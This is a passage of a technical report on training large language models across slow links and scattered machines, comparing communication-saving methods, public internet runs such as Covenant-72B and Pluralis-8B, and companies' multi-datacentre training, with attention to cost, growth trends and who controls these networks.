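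DeMo did worse when Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) compared it with other methods in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. Their own method, SparseLoCo, combines DiLoCo's long intervals between exchanges with sparsification, two-bit values and error feedback. They trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight replicas. SparseLoCo and DiLoCo exchanged updates every 15 steps.

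| Method | Exchanges | Size of one update | Total over the run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit values | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.8% of values | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, 3% of values | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

When it sent 3% of the values, SparseLoCo sent about 890 times less data than data parallelism, a factor of 15 from sending updates less often and 59 from making them smaller. By the scaling law of Charles and colleagues, its slightly higher loss would take about 8% more computation to make up. DeMo's loss is 5% higher than data parallelism's, which would take nearly three times the computation to make up. Training length may explain part of the disagreement about DeMo, because Peng and colleagues trained on at least 85 tokens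 per parameter and Sarfi and colleagues trained on 20.

When Sarfi and colleagues added sparsification to DiLoCo, quality fell sharply, probably because DiLoCo's outer momentum kept repeating the few large values that were sent. SparseLoCo drops the outer momentum, and the saved leftovers seem to replace it, since they also carry movement from one round into the next. Sending a random 3% of values instead of the largest 3% raised the loss substantially, from 2.70 to 2.98. Two bits per value did as well as 32, but one bit raised the loss to 4.79.

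The 890-fold saving also depends on the short interval between exchanges. When replicas exchanged every 50 steps, the best loss was 2.78, and reaching it took messages with 12.5% of the values, four times as many as with exchanges every 15 steps. Total traffic was about the same, but the model was worse. Longer intervals and sparser messages are partly substitutes, because a replica that trains for longer accumulates more changes to send. With 32 replicas, the best loss rose to 2.88, which was still better than DiLoCo's 2.93.

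In the largest comparison, which used 2 billion parameters and 16 replicas, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36 and data parallelism reached 2.34. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters, but nobody trained the same model conventionally for comparison.

### How precise an update must be

Long-distance fibre links are built to deliver practically every bit correctly, 99.999% of the time. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, tested whether training needs this reliability by simulating four sites that exchange updates through a hub every 50 steps. The main test trained a network of only 22,000 parameters on a toy task. Sending 5 bits per value raised the loss by 0.4%, 4 bits by 1.8% and 3 bits by 5.2%, so Reddy took 5 bits as the requirement. Sites could also miss about 2% of rounds with little harm. Over 1,000 kilometres, using 5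 bits instead of 16 would triple the number of updates a link can carry, while tolerating missed rounds would add only another 6%.

Even for the toy task, 5 bits isn't a firm minimum. Those figures come from 40 rounds of training. After 640 rounds, the penalty at 4 bits had grown to 86% because the hub applied exact updates while the sites applied rounded ones, so their models drifted apart. When the hub applied the same rounded updates as the sites, the penalty disappeared at both 4 and 5 bits.

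Reddy also trained a language model with 70 million parameters in a single run of 340 rounds. Sending one bit per value did no visible harm, but the model was still far from fully trained, and the same one-bit code failed on the toy task. Reddy concludes only that the number of bits needed per value is between 1 and 5. SparseLoCo's success with 2 bits is better evidence because it comes from complete training runs on much larger models. However, SparseLoCo relies on error feedback, which Reddy's codes didn't use.

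### Exchanging updates with only some replicas

Sparse messages are harder to combine than full ones. An ordinary all-reduce adds the replicas' values together as they pass around a ring, which works because every replica sends values for the same positions. Replicas that send only their largest values choose different positions, so the simplest solution is to send every replica's message to every other replica. Each replica's traffic then grows with the number of replicas. With eight replicas and 17-megabyte messages, each would send 120 megabytes per exchange, compared with about 900 for 8-bit DiLoCo. With 60 replicas, the two methods would send the same amount. A central server that combines the messages would avoid this growth, as might better ways of adding them along the ring.

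Another solution is peer-to-peer averaging, in which each replica exchanges weights with only a few partners. These change at random every round, so information still spreads through the whole network. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) tested this with full-size messages and an exchange every 30 steps. With two partners each, eight replicas of a 551-million-parameter model matched DiLoCo's loss of 2.64. With 16 replicas, the loss was higher than DiLoCo's, at 2.72 against 2.67. Sending a whole model to two partners takes slightly more data than an all-reduce, but a slow machine delays only its partners.

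*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) added sparsification and error feedback. Replicas that average with different partners no longer hold identical weights, so lowering a weight by 0.1 would produce a different value on each replica. SPICE therefore sends the new value of each selected weight instead of the change. In the main tests, each replica sent 3% of its values to half of the others after every step. The table gives results for a 134-million-parameter model, which reached a loss of 3.17 with ordinary data parallelism.

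| Replicas | Partners | Values each replica sends, relative to model size | The same for an all-reduce | SPICE's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.125 | 1.75 | 3.19 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.5 | 1.94 | 3.20 |
| 128 | 64 | 2.0 | 1.98 | 3.23 |

Quality holds up very well as replicas are added. Averaging full-size messages with two partners gave 3.37 at 128 replicas. But the number of partners grows with the number of replicas, and by 128 replicas SPICE no longer saves data and sends more than an all-reduce would when the positions are counted.

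SPICE still handles bad connections better than data parallelism. In one test, the researchers limited the links between two groups of replicas to 100 megabits per second for five minutes. SPICE kept about two-thirds of its speed, or 86% when replicas stopped waiting for late messages, while data parallelism failed to complete most of its updates. That test used eight graphics chips in a single machine with artificially slowed links, and the quality results come from a simulator. The largest model, a mixture of experts with 7 billion parameters, reached a loss of 2.368 with eight replicas, compared with 2.362 for data parallelism. Because SPICE exchanged data after every step, these tests don't show whether it would keep its savings with long intervals between exchanges.

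### The memory limit at each site

Data parallelism requires every site to hold a whole replica of the model, however small the messages become. This matters for oversight because it sets a minimum size for each site. With the working space that training needs, one replica of DeepSeek-V3 would fill the memory of roughly 70 to 170 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips would draw 0.1 to 0.2 megawatts, which is a small machine room by industry standards but far more than a household could run. For the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, one replica would take 7,000 to 18,000 H100s and about 9 to 23 megawatts, although chips with more memory would lower the count.

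Pipeline parallelism removes that minimum by giving each machine only a few layers, but it sends a lot of data for a slow link. In the earlier example of four machines, the busiest ones send 1.6 gigabytes per update. Sending that over home broadband would take three and a half minutes, while the computing for the update takes 1.25 seconds.

### Pipelines over slow links

Larger models make better use of a pipeline with slow connections. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) explains this with what it calls the square-cube law, under which arithmetic grows with the cube of a matrix's size and data only with the square. This is also why small matrices are inefficient inside a cluster. In a language model processing a fixed amount of text, doubling the width of the layers quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data sent, so the model does twice as much computing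 per byte.

They measured how busy each chip stayed over a link of 500 megabits per second:

| Model | Busy, with no added latency | Busy, with 100 milliseconds of latency |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, a small language model from 2018 | 18% | 3% |
| Layers 4,096 numbers wide | 32% | 15% |
| Layers as wide as GPT-3's, 12,288 | 82% | 60% |

The chips were Nvidia V100s, which date from 2017. A faster chip finishes its work sooner and then waits for the link, so a modern chip would be idle much more of the time on the same connection. In the paper's tests with compressed messages and a model that reused the same weights for many layers, low-power T4 chips ran at 92% of their best possible speed and the faster A100s at 66%. With ordinary layers, the figures fell to 46% and 32%.

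Ryabinin and colleagues also had to handle machines dropping out, since a fixed pipeline stops when any one of them fails. In SWARM, several machines hold each group of layers, and each slice of text goes to whichever of them is available, with faster machines getting more. If one group loses too many machines, machines from other groups switch to it and download its weights. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model for about four weeks on 400 T4 GPUs, rented cheaply because the cloud provider could take them back at any time. The model learned at about the same rate per step as in a conventional run.

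### Compressing what passes between layers

Methods that compress updates work badly on activations. An error in an update affects only one change to the weights and can be corrected later through error feedback, but an error in an activation feeds into the next layer's calculation and can grow through the layers that follow. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) tried to compress activations about 100-fold with sparsification and other standard methods, and training failed.

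Their alternative is to restrict the model so that its activations contain less information to begin with. A point in a room needs three coordinates, but a point on a tabletop needs only two if everyone knows where the table is. In the same way, each token's activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and Ramasinghe and colleagues restricted the weights so that everything the layers add to it lies in a known space of 40 dimensions. If x<sub>0</sub> is the token's vector before the first layer and U is a fixed table of 4,096 by 40 numbers describing that space, a machine sends

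z = (x − x<sub>0</sub>)U

which is only 40 numbers, and the next machine recovers the activation as

x = zU<sup>T</sup> + x<sub>0</sub>

Every machine stores U and the fixed part of the token vectors, so the machines don't have to send them with each message. The same method compresses the gradients they send back.

Compressing the messages loses no information, but the restricted model might learn less well. A 2-billion-parameter model over 80-megabit links processed 592 tokens per second, compared with 36 without compression and 603 over data-centre links. An 8-billion-parameter model split across four regions of the world ran as fast as it did in one region, and 13 times faster than without compression. These results mostly measure speed, and the 2-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 26 million tokens in 12 hours. Better evidence on quality comes from a 640-million-parameter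 model trained on 12 billion tokens, which reached a perplexity of 12.53, compared with 12.61 for the unrestricted version (lower is better).

Avraham and colleagues, who used this compression in the Pluralis run, extend the square-cube argument to larger models. They calculate that the bandwidth needed per unit of computation falls as layers get wider and as each machine holds more of them. Latency also matters less, because machines do more computing per message. But this assumes that chip speed stays fixed, and chips have been improving faster than networks. If machines run out of memory, a larger model also has to be split across more of them, which adds delays. Machines that hold larger pieces of the model take longer to download them when they join.

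### Which savings work together

In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested subspace compression and SparseLoCo together on eight replicas of a 512-million-parameter model, each split into four pipeline stages. The combination worked, but compressing activations 8-fold raised the loss by 3.8%, and compressing them 96-fold raised it by 8.1%. Offsetting these increases would take about 2 and 5 times as much computation, respectively, according to the scaling law of Charles and colleagues.

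Part of that penalty comes from the compression itself. When Obeidi and colleagues used it with ordinary data parallelism, 8-fold compression still raised the loss by 2.2%, whereas Ramasinghe and colleagues had reported no loss at 100-fold. Obeidi and colleagues left some parts of the original method out of their main tests, but adding those parts back one at a time didn't help. The penalty for combining the methods also rose with model size, from 2.3% at 178 million parameters to 5.9% at 1 billion. Obeidi and colleagues call the last figure consistent with the results for smaller models, which seems generous. The 1-billion-parameter test used two replicas and a smaller batch, so the rise may not be a real trend, but the results give no sign that the penalty shrinks as models grow.

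In a mixed network, where half the replicas sit in well-connected data centres and don't need compression, the penalty at 8-fold compression falls from 3.8% to 3.3%. Training such a network on 20% more text brought it almost level with uncompressed SparseLoCo, at 2.75 against 2.73.

For each combination, the table shows the largest model with a direct quality comparison. The comparison is with SparseLoCo alone in the last row and with data parallelism in the other rows.

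| Methods combined | Parameters | Replicas | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long intervals, sparsification and 2-bit values (SparseLoCo) | 2 billion | 16 | 0.9% |
| Long intervals and peer-to-peer averaging | 551 million | 16 | 3.0% |
| Sparsification and peer-to-peer averaging (SPICE) | 7 billion, mixture of experts | 8 | 0.3% |
| SparseLoCo and 8-fold subspace compression | 1 billion | 2 | 5.9% |

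Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model using compressed pipelines and a different kind of sparse averaging, but this was a public run, not a controlled experiment. All these models are very small by current standards. The 2-billion-parameter comparison took about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, roughly a millionth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

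## What has been trained over the public internet

Most of the experiments described so far used machines that one organisation controlled, so they couldn't show whether strangers would lend enough chips over the internet, keep them running and send back honest results. Three public training runs give some evidence on this.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
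| Date | 2024 | Released March 2026 | May to June 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Total FLOP | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Machines at one time | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | About 24 on average, with at least 8 B200s each | About 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis, with 1 chip each |
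| Duration | Probably over 19 days | About 3 months | 40 days |

The totals come from the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. For Pluralis-8B, that gives

6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> during the run, about a fifth more. The durations of the first two runs are estimates based on the figures below.

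### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

Prime Intellect approved every participant in INTELLECT-1 in advance. The servers used DiLoCo and exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. They computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 8 minutes, so the chips were computing 82% of the time. Training would have taken 19 days if all 112 chips had been present throughout and had computed at 40% of their peak speed. It probably took longer, because those 112 chips were in 14 servers, the most that ever took part at once.

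Covenant AI let anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation after the H100, join the run. Each participant held a complete copy of the model and used SparseLoCo to exchange small, two-bit updates every 30 steps. *Covenant-72B* reports that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. At that pace, the run's 6,190 rounds would take 91 days.

The reported communication time seems too short for the reported links, which carried at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. A compressed update for a model of this size is about 2 gigabytes. A peer that collects updates from 19 others has to download 38 gigabytes, which takes 10 minutes at 500 megabits per second. Either some peers had faster links, or part of the transfer happened during the 20 minutes set aside for computing. Even with the full delay, the chips would have been busy more than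 60% of the time, so the run would still have been workable.

Accepting updates from strangers creates a problem that a company doesn't have. A peer might send random numbers, or copy somebody else's work, and still claim a reward. The run therefore used a program called a validator, which tested a sample of the updates in each round:

1. The validator measured the model's loss on a little text, applied one peer's update and measured the loss again.
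2. It repeated the test on text assigned to that peer and on other text. An update that helped more with the other text counted against the peer, because it suggested that the peer hadn't trained on its own share.
3. It combined these results with earlier scores and simpler checks, such as whether the peer's model was up to date, and chose at most 20 updates.
4. The peers scaled the chosen updates to similar sizes before averaging them, so that no single peer could dominate the result.

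On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates but only 16.9 contributed to the model. Part of the surplus was intentional, because spare peers could replace any that dropped out. Still, the network did about 44% more work than went into the model.

At least 70 peers took part over the whole run. That number counts identities on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for computing work. *Covenant-72B* calls it a lower bound, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one owner could hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent participants.

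### Quality compared with models trained in one place

*Covenant-72B* tested its own model and several others on the same seven sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives each model's average score and its score on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects and on which guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Where it was trained | Total FLOP | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 57.7% | 32.7% |
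| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 49.0% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| K2, 65 billion parameters | One cluster | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 69.3% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 71.3% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2, which was trained with slightly more computation. This is the best available sign that internet training can produce a model of normal quality at this scale, but the comparison isn't controlled. Covenant AI trained mainly on DCLM, a 2024 collection of filtered web text that didn't exist when Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. The company finished training with 14 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics, and this step alone raised the model's MMLU score from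 62.5% to 67.1%. Better data could therefore hide a loss of quality from the training method. After both models were trained further as chatbots, Covenant-72B scored higher than K2 on one mathematics test (26% against 19%) and lower on another (64% against 79%).

Consilience, a model that the start-up Nous Research trained over the internet, used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored much lower, with an MMLU result no better than guessing. The cause isn't clear, because the tested version came from the first stage of an unfinished project, and its data and communication method both differed from Covenant's.

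INTELLECT-1 looks about as capable as is normal for the amount of computation used to train it. Epoch AI estimated from published test results that its general ability was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that took about as much computation to train.

None of these models was close to the frontier when it appeared. Clark points out in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B matched a model Meta had released in 2023.

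### Pluralis-8B and machines that come and go

Pluralis wanted to use much smaller machines than Covenant AI did, so its system, Agora, divided the model into seven stages so that no contributor had to hold a full copy of the model. Programs called trainers sent each passage of text through one machine in every stage and then back again. Agora compressed the messages between stages so that they were small enough for internet links. Machines in the same stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps.

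The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. 330 machines from 176 operators took part, though no more than about 60 at once. They joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting machines that left and came back.

These arrivals and departures did little harm. Training speed held at about 170,000 tokens per second apart from two brief drops. One came when a middle stage lost many machines, and the other when too few trainers were running to keep the stages supplied with text. The training loss rose around step 40,000, after a large group of contributors left at once, but recovered within a few thousand steps, which took a day or two.

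Each new machine did need time before it could contribute. Its downloaded copy was usually out of date, so it spent 400 steps only receiving averaged weights, then another 100 training on real text before its work counted. At about 50 seconds per step, this took about seven hours. If all 669 arrivals had completed this process, it would have used nearly a tenth of the time contributors gave.

The method can also tolerate only a limited number of failures. In a separate test with a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues made machines fail on purpose, and learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of them completed an exchange. Agora therefore removes any machine that fails two exchanges out of three.

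The run was 63% as efficient as a centralised one, measured in tokens processed per second for each unit of the chips' advertised speed. The baseline was a similar model on a cluster of H100s. This figure does not measure what the model learned. Contributors' chips, which handled the middle stages, were active less than half the time, while the chips Pluralis ran itself, in the first and last stages, were active more than 80% of the time. At the baseline's efficiency, about 26 H100s in one room would have processed text as fast as the whole network.

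Evidence on the model's quality is weaker. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster, and its loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's. But the reference model used the same compression and partial averaging, and its training stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable machines and links did little harm, but it can't show how much harm the compression did. Obeidi and colleagues had found that compressing activations raised the loss even with ordinary data parallelism.

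The term "consumer hardware" is also only partly accurate. Of the contributed machines, 55% had RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards, and the rest had professional or data-centre cards. Every machine needed 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The median machine had 703 megabits per second and 504 gigabytes of memory, which very few home computers have. Many of the contributors were probably running servers with gaming cards, perhaps rented ones.

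Pluralis supplied a large share of the computing power too. Its machines in the first and last stages accounted for 30% of the total. It also ran four machines in each of the five middle stages, and if those had the same chips, its share was about 56%. The run had hundreds of contributors, but it might not have worked without the company's hardware.

### Growth compared with the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs were roughly 1,000 times larger but growing only about 5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 4 each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI estimated five and a half.

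The growth rate is high largely because the starting point was low. A 600,000-fold increase that ends at 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP must have begun at about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in under an hour. Growing from there mostly required researchers to make a one-time move from demonstrations to serious hardware.

The 2026 runs haven't kept up with the trend of 20-fold growth a year. Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, used 8 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, reported 15 months earlier. That is growth of about 5 times a year, the same as at the frontier. If the trend had held, a run in March 2026 would have used 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about five times as much as Covenant-72B.

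The result is less clear if the test starts from Epoch AI's range for the largest runs of 2025, 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Three months of growth would raise that range to 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which includes Covenant-72B's total. By December 2026, however, the trend implies at least 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, more than twice that total. Pluralis-8B was far below the trend, but it isn't a fair test because Pluralis limited the number of contributors and excluded nearly all data-centre chips to try the most difficult conditions.

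A larger run could still restore the trend. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces internet training of a 100-billion-parameter model, but a conventional model that large would need more than 800 billion tokens to exceed Covenant-72B's total training compute. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a model ten times larger, on the part of Bittensor that Covenant AI had used. At 20 tokens per parameter, a conventional model of that size would take 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The network that trained Covenant-72B would need about 60 years for this at the same speed, so the plan depends on a far bigger network, a much sparser model or much less text.

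Grok 4 used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B and about 19,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. The gap between the largest known centralized and internet-based runs is therefore about what it was in December 2025. On average, about 135 chips at a time contributed updates to Covenant-72B, slightly fewer than would fit in two of the 51,000 racks in the plan for a 10-gigawatt run.

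### How much computing power a network could gather

Past growth can't show where growth will stop, so Epoch AI looked at how much computing power other open networks had attracted. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. It reached a peak of 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, so a network of that size could in 100 days perform

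2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is about 40 times Covenant-72B's total and similar to GPT-4's, but only 4% of Grok 4's. It assumes that the network stays at its peak for all 100 days and that training uses every operation. Relaxing these assumptions greatly reduces the total.

| Assumption | Result over 100 days |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
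| A peak of 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, a lower published figure | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Training also uses only 24% of that speed, as in the Pluralis run | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 10,000 replicas also need six times as much computation for the same quality | Equivalent to 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay by the founder of Pluralis, gives the lower peak. It adds that the peak was temporary and normal capacity was much lower. With every deduction applied, the volunteers would train a model about as good as Covenant-72B. The last deduction may be too harsh, since a network that splits its model into stages needs fewer replicas. The peak dates from 2020, and graphics chips have since become many times faster at the arithmetic that training uses, so the same number of volunteers could contribute much more now. The range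 of plausible answers is therefore very wide.

Machines in the more recent Pluralis run had an average advertised speed of roughly 290 trillion operations per second and used about 20% of it. Matching Grok 4's total training compute in 100 days would take about a million such machines, before allowing for any loss of quality. Only 612 different internet addresses ever asked to join the run, though demand did exceed its limit of 60 and two-thirds of those addresses never got in.

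Bitcoin is the more optimistic comparison, because it pays its participants. Epoch AI estimated the network's infrastructure at about $30 billion by multiplying its size by the cost of new mining equipment. That would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, six times as large as Grok 4's.

The comparison concerns money, because Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train a model. It assumes that a training network could persuade people to invest $30 billion in new AI chips, and that scattered buyers would get as much for their money as a company building one large site. The equipment price came from IREN, a listed, industrial-scale Bitcoin miner. A training network that grew as Bitcoin mining did might have many owners and still consist largely of big, visible sites.

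Long compared electricity use instead. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 240 megawatts. Long concluded that an open protocol could gather far more computing power than any company. The comparison is weaker now that Crusoe has designed a single site that could grow to 10 gigawatts.

From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which implies that they now train at about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. In the same article, Epoch AI puts Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second and frontier data centres at 300 times that speed, but 10<sup>17</sup> fits the finished run better. Covenant-72B's computation, spread over three months, averages about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, which would make a frontier data centre about 5,000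 times faster.

### Cost, incentives and memory

Long argued that scattered machines could be cheap to run. They don't need a data centre's cooling, which Long put at about 40% of operating costs, and they can use small sources of cheap power, such as landfill gas. Their owners may have bought them for something else, so it matters less if they sit idle part of the time. Long also thought price was secondary, because customers choose the best model and a big enough network would produce it.

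The runs so far don't support the cost argument. Macrocosmos estimates that a Covenant peer costs about $50 an hour, or roughly $2.7 million for 24.4 peers over three months. Each peer is the same kind of server that a company would use in a cluster, so renting them in separate places saves nothing on hardware, and the network loses some of their work to communication and unused updates. Idle gaming computers would be cheaper, but the Pluralis run seems to have attracted few of them. The argument about quality requires networks to grow larger than companies, and they are still about 1,000 times smaller.

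Training over the public internet also depends on people wanting to take part. A Bitcoin miner earns money under fixed rules, and anyone can check the work almost instantly. Checking a training update takes more computation and yields only a score. The reward is also less dependable, since Covenant's peers earned a cryptocurrency whose price changes from day to day. TAO, Bittensor's token, fell by 15% within two hours of Covenant AI's announcement in April 2026 that it was leaving the network. Pluralis proposes to keep a model's weights spread across the network so that contributors can share in whatever the model earns. A frontier company has little reason to join either kind of network because it can afford a more efficient data centre, as Epoch AI notes.

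Memory requirements create a tradeoff between the number of possible contributors and the size of the run. Covenant required each peer to have eight B200s, enough to hold a full replica of the model. Macrocosmos observes that this kept almost everyone out, although nobody had to ask permission. Splitting the model into stages lets much smaller machines take part but adds delays. Long calculated that one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up only about 2 gigabytes. So far, the network of powerful servers has done 18 times as much computation as the network of single cards.

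### Who controls these networks

Covenant AI and Pluralis both call their runs "permissionless", meaning anyone with suitable equipment can join. In both cases, a few people still had a great deal of control.

Covenant AI's developers changed the training settings during the run when progress slowed. The validator decided whose updates counted, and every peer uploaded its updates to storage run by a single company, Cloudflare. Three people controlled upgrades to Bittensor, the underlying blockchain. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left because Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled that group. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's projects and selling tokens to pressure the company.

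Steeves denied that he could suspend payments and said that the token sales were small. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that he did not respond to the claim about controlling upgrades. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that taking part in an open network doesn't give people an equal say in how it runs. A network can also outlast the company that made it prominent, as others soon renamed Covenant AI's old project and announced the trillion-parameter plan.

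Pluralis had more direct control. Avraham and colleagues say that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis ran the first and last stages, did all the averaging on its own machines, and chose which data each trainer used. A single service, the Authorizer, handled admission. It checked each machine's hardware and connection, verified that its software was unmodified, and assigned it to a stage. It then issued a short-lived digital pass, so Pluralis could expel a machine by not renewing its pass.

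Pluralis also monitored the run. One service recorded which machines were present and compared them with the admission records. Another collected each machine's chip use, memory and network traffic. The company didn't know many of the contributors personally and couldn't inspect their computers, but it had a record of their accounts and machines. A regulator who wanted to know the size of the run, or to have a participant removed, could have started by contacting Pluralis.

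Avraham and colleagues also claim that no single party ever has the complete weights. That was true of the outside contributors, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved copies of each stage, so it could have assembled the whole model.

Some of this control is optional. Pluralis has published Agora's code, and Avraham and colleagues say the training programs can run without the admission and monitoring services, which are meant to help strangers cooperate and to show what is going on. A group whose members already trusted each other could leave those services out, though it would have to supply the fast, reliable machines that Pluralis provided. Avraham and colleagues hope eventually to do without any central coordinator.

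## What companies have trained across linked data centres

Companies have trained models across their own data centres on a far larger scale than any network that trains over the internet, although they publish much less about how they did it. They can lay their own fibre, and they don't have to check strangers' work or pay strangers in cryptocurrency.

### What developers have said about their own runs

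Google trained the first Gemini models at more than one site, according to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. *Multicluster training*, a set of notes that collects companies' statements on the subject, quotes him and summarises Google's technical paper on Gemini. According to that summary, Google grouped its own chips into superpods of 4,096 and put one replica of the model in each. The replicas trained in step, using data parallelism between superpods, some of which were in different data centres. Epoch AI reports that Google trained the later Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across several buildings near each other. Neither account gives a distance or a link speed.

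*Multicluster training* reports that OpenAI has confirmed training GPT-4.5 on several clusters. Those clusters may have shared a power grid. This is an inference from an OpenAI paper on electricity use, which describes large training jobs in general as filling most of one data centre or even several "in the same grid". Even on one grid, the clusters could have been far apart, since a single grid serves most of the eastern United States.

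Meta has published the most detail. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. Meta used data parallelism between buildings, pipeline parallelism between the large zones of chips within a building, and tensor parallelism only inside a zone. The links between buildings could carry roughly an eighth to a third of what the chips could send if they all transmitted at once. That was enough, because only 11.3% of the traffic went between buildings and the chips could keep computing during most of the exchange.

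Li and colleagues don't state how far apart the buildings used to train Llama 4 were, but their delay figures set a limit. Between buildings, 99% of messages arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 inside a building. Light travels 17 kilometres through fibre in 85 microseconds, so the buildings were probably no further apart than that.

### A test over 1,000 kilometres

NVIDIA ran the best-documented long-distance test of ordinary data parallelism, using a model with 340 billion parameters. It first trained the model on 3,072 chips in one of Oracle's data centres in Chicago, then split the same number of chips equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Training across the two sites ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed. The chips achieved 49% of their theoretical peak, compared with 51% at the single site.

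A message's round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as light needs to travel through 2,000 kilometres of fibre. The cable probably took an indirect route, and network equipment adds some delay. Calculations that use straight-line distance may therefore understate latency by about half, but the extra delay makes little difference to data parallelism.

The test relied on a hierarchical all-reduce, which has three steps:

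1. The chips in each data centre add their gradients together, and each chip ends up with the site's total for one slice of the model.
2. Each chip combines its slice with the matching slice from the other site.
3. The chips in each data centre share the finished slices with each other.

Only the second step of the hierarchical all-reduce uses the link between sites. In a single ring through both sites, every round would wait for the slowest link. With 1,024 chips in the ring and a delay of 1 millisecond between sites, the 2,046 rounds of an all-reduce would take at least 2 seconds. The hierarchical version crosses the link only twice, which adds 2 milliseconds of delay. Li and colleagues found this problem in simulations of groups of 1,024 chips, where delays on the link came to dominate communication time.

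NVIDIA's account gives no figures for the model's quality. This matters little, because replicas that combine their gradients at every step make the same updates as they would in one building, apart from rounding. The account also omits the link speed, which matters more because it would show how much bandwidth the 96% depended on. The test was also about a thirtieth the size of Meta's Llama 4 deployment, and NVIDIA sells equipment for this kind of training.

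### The networks of 2025 and 2026

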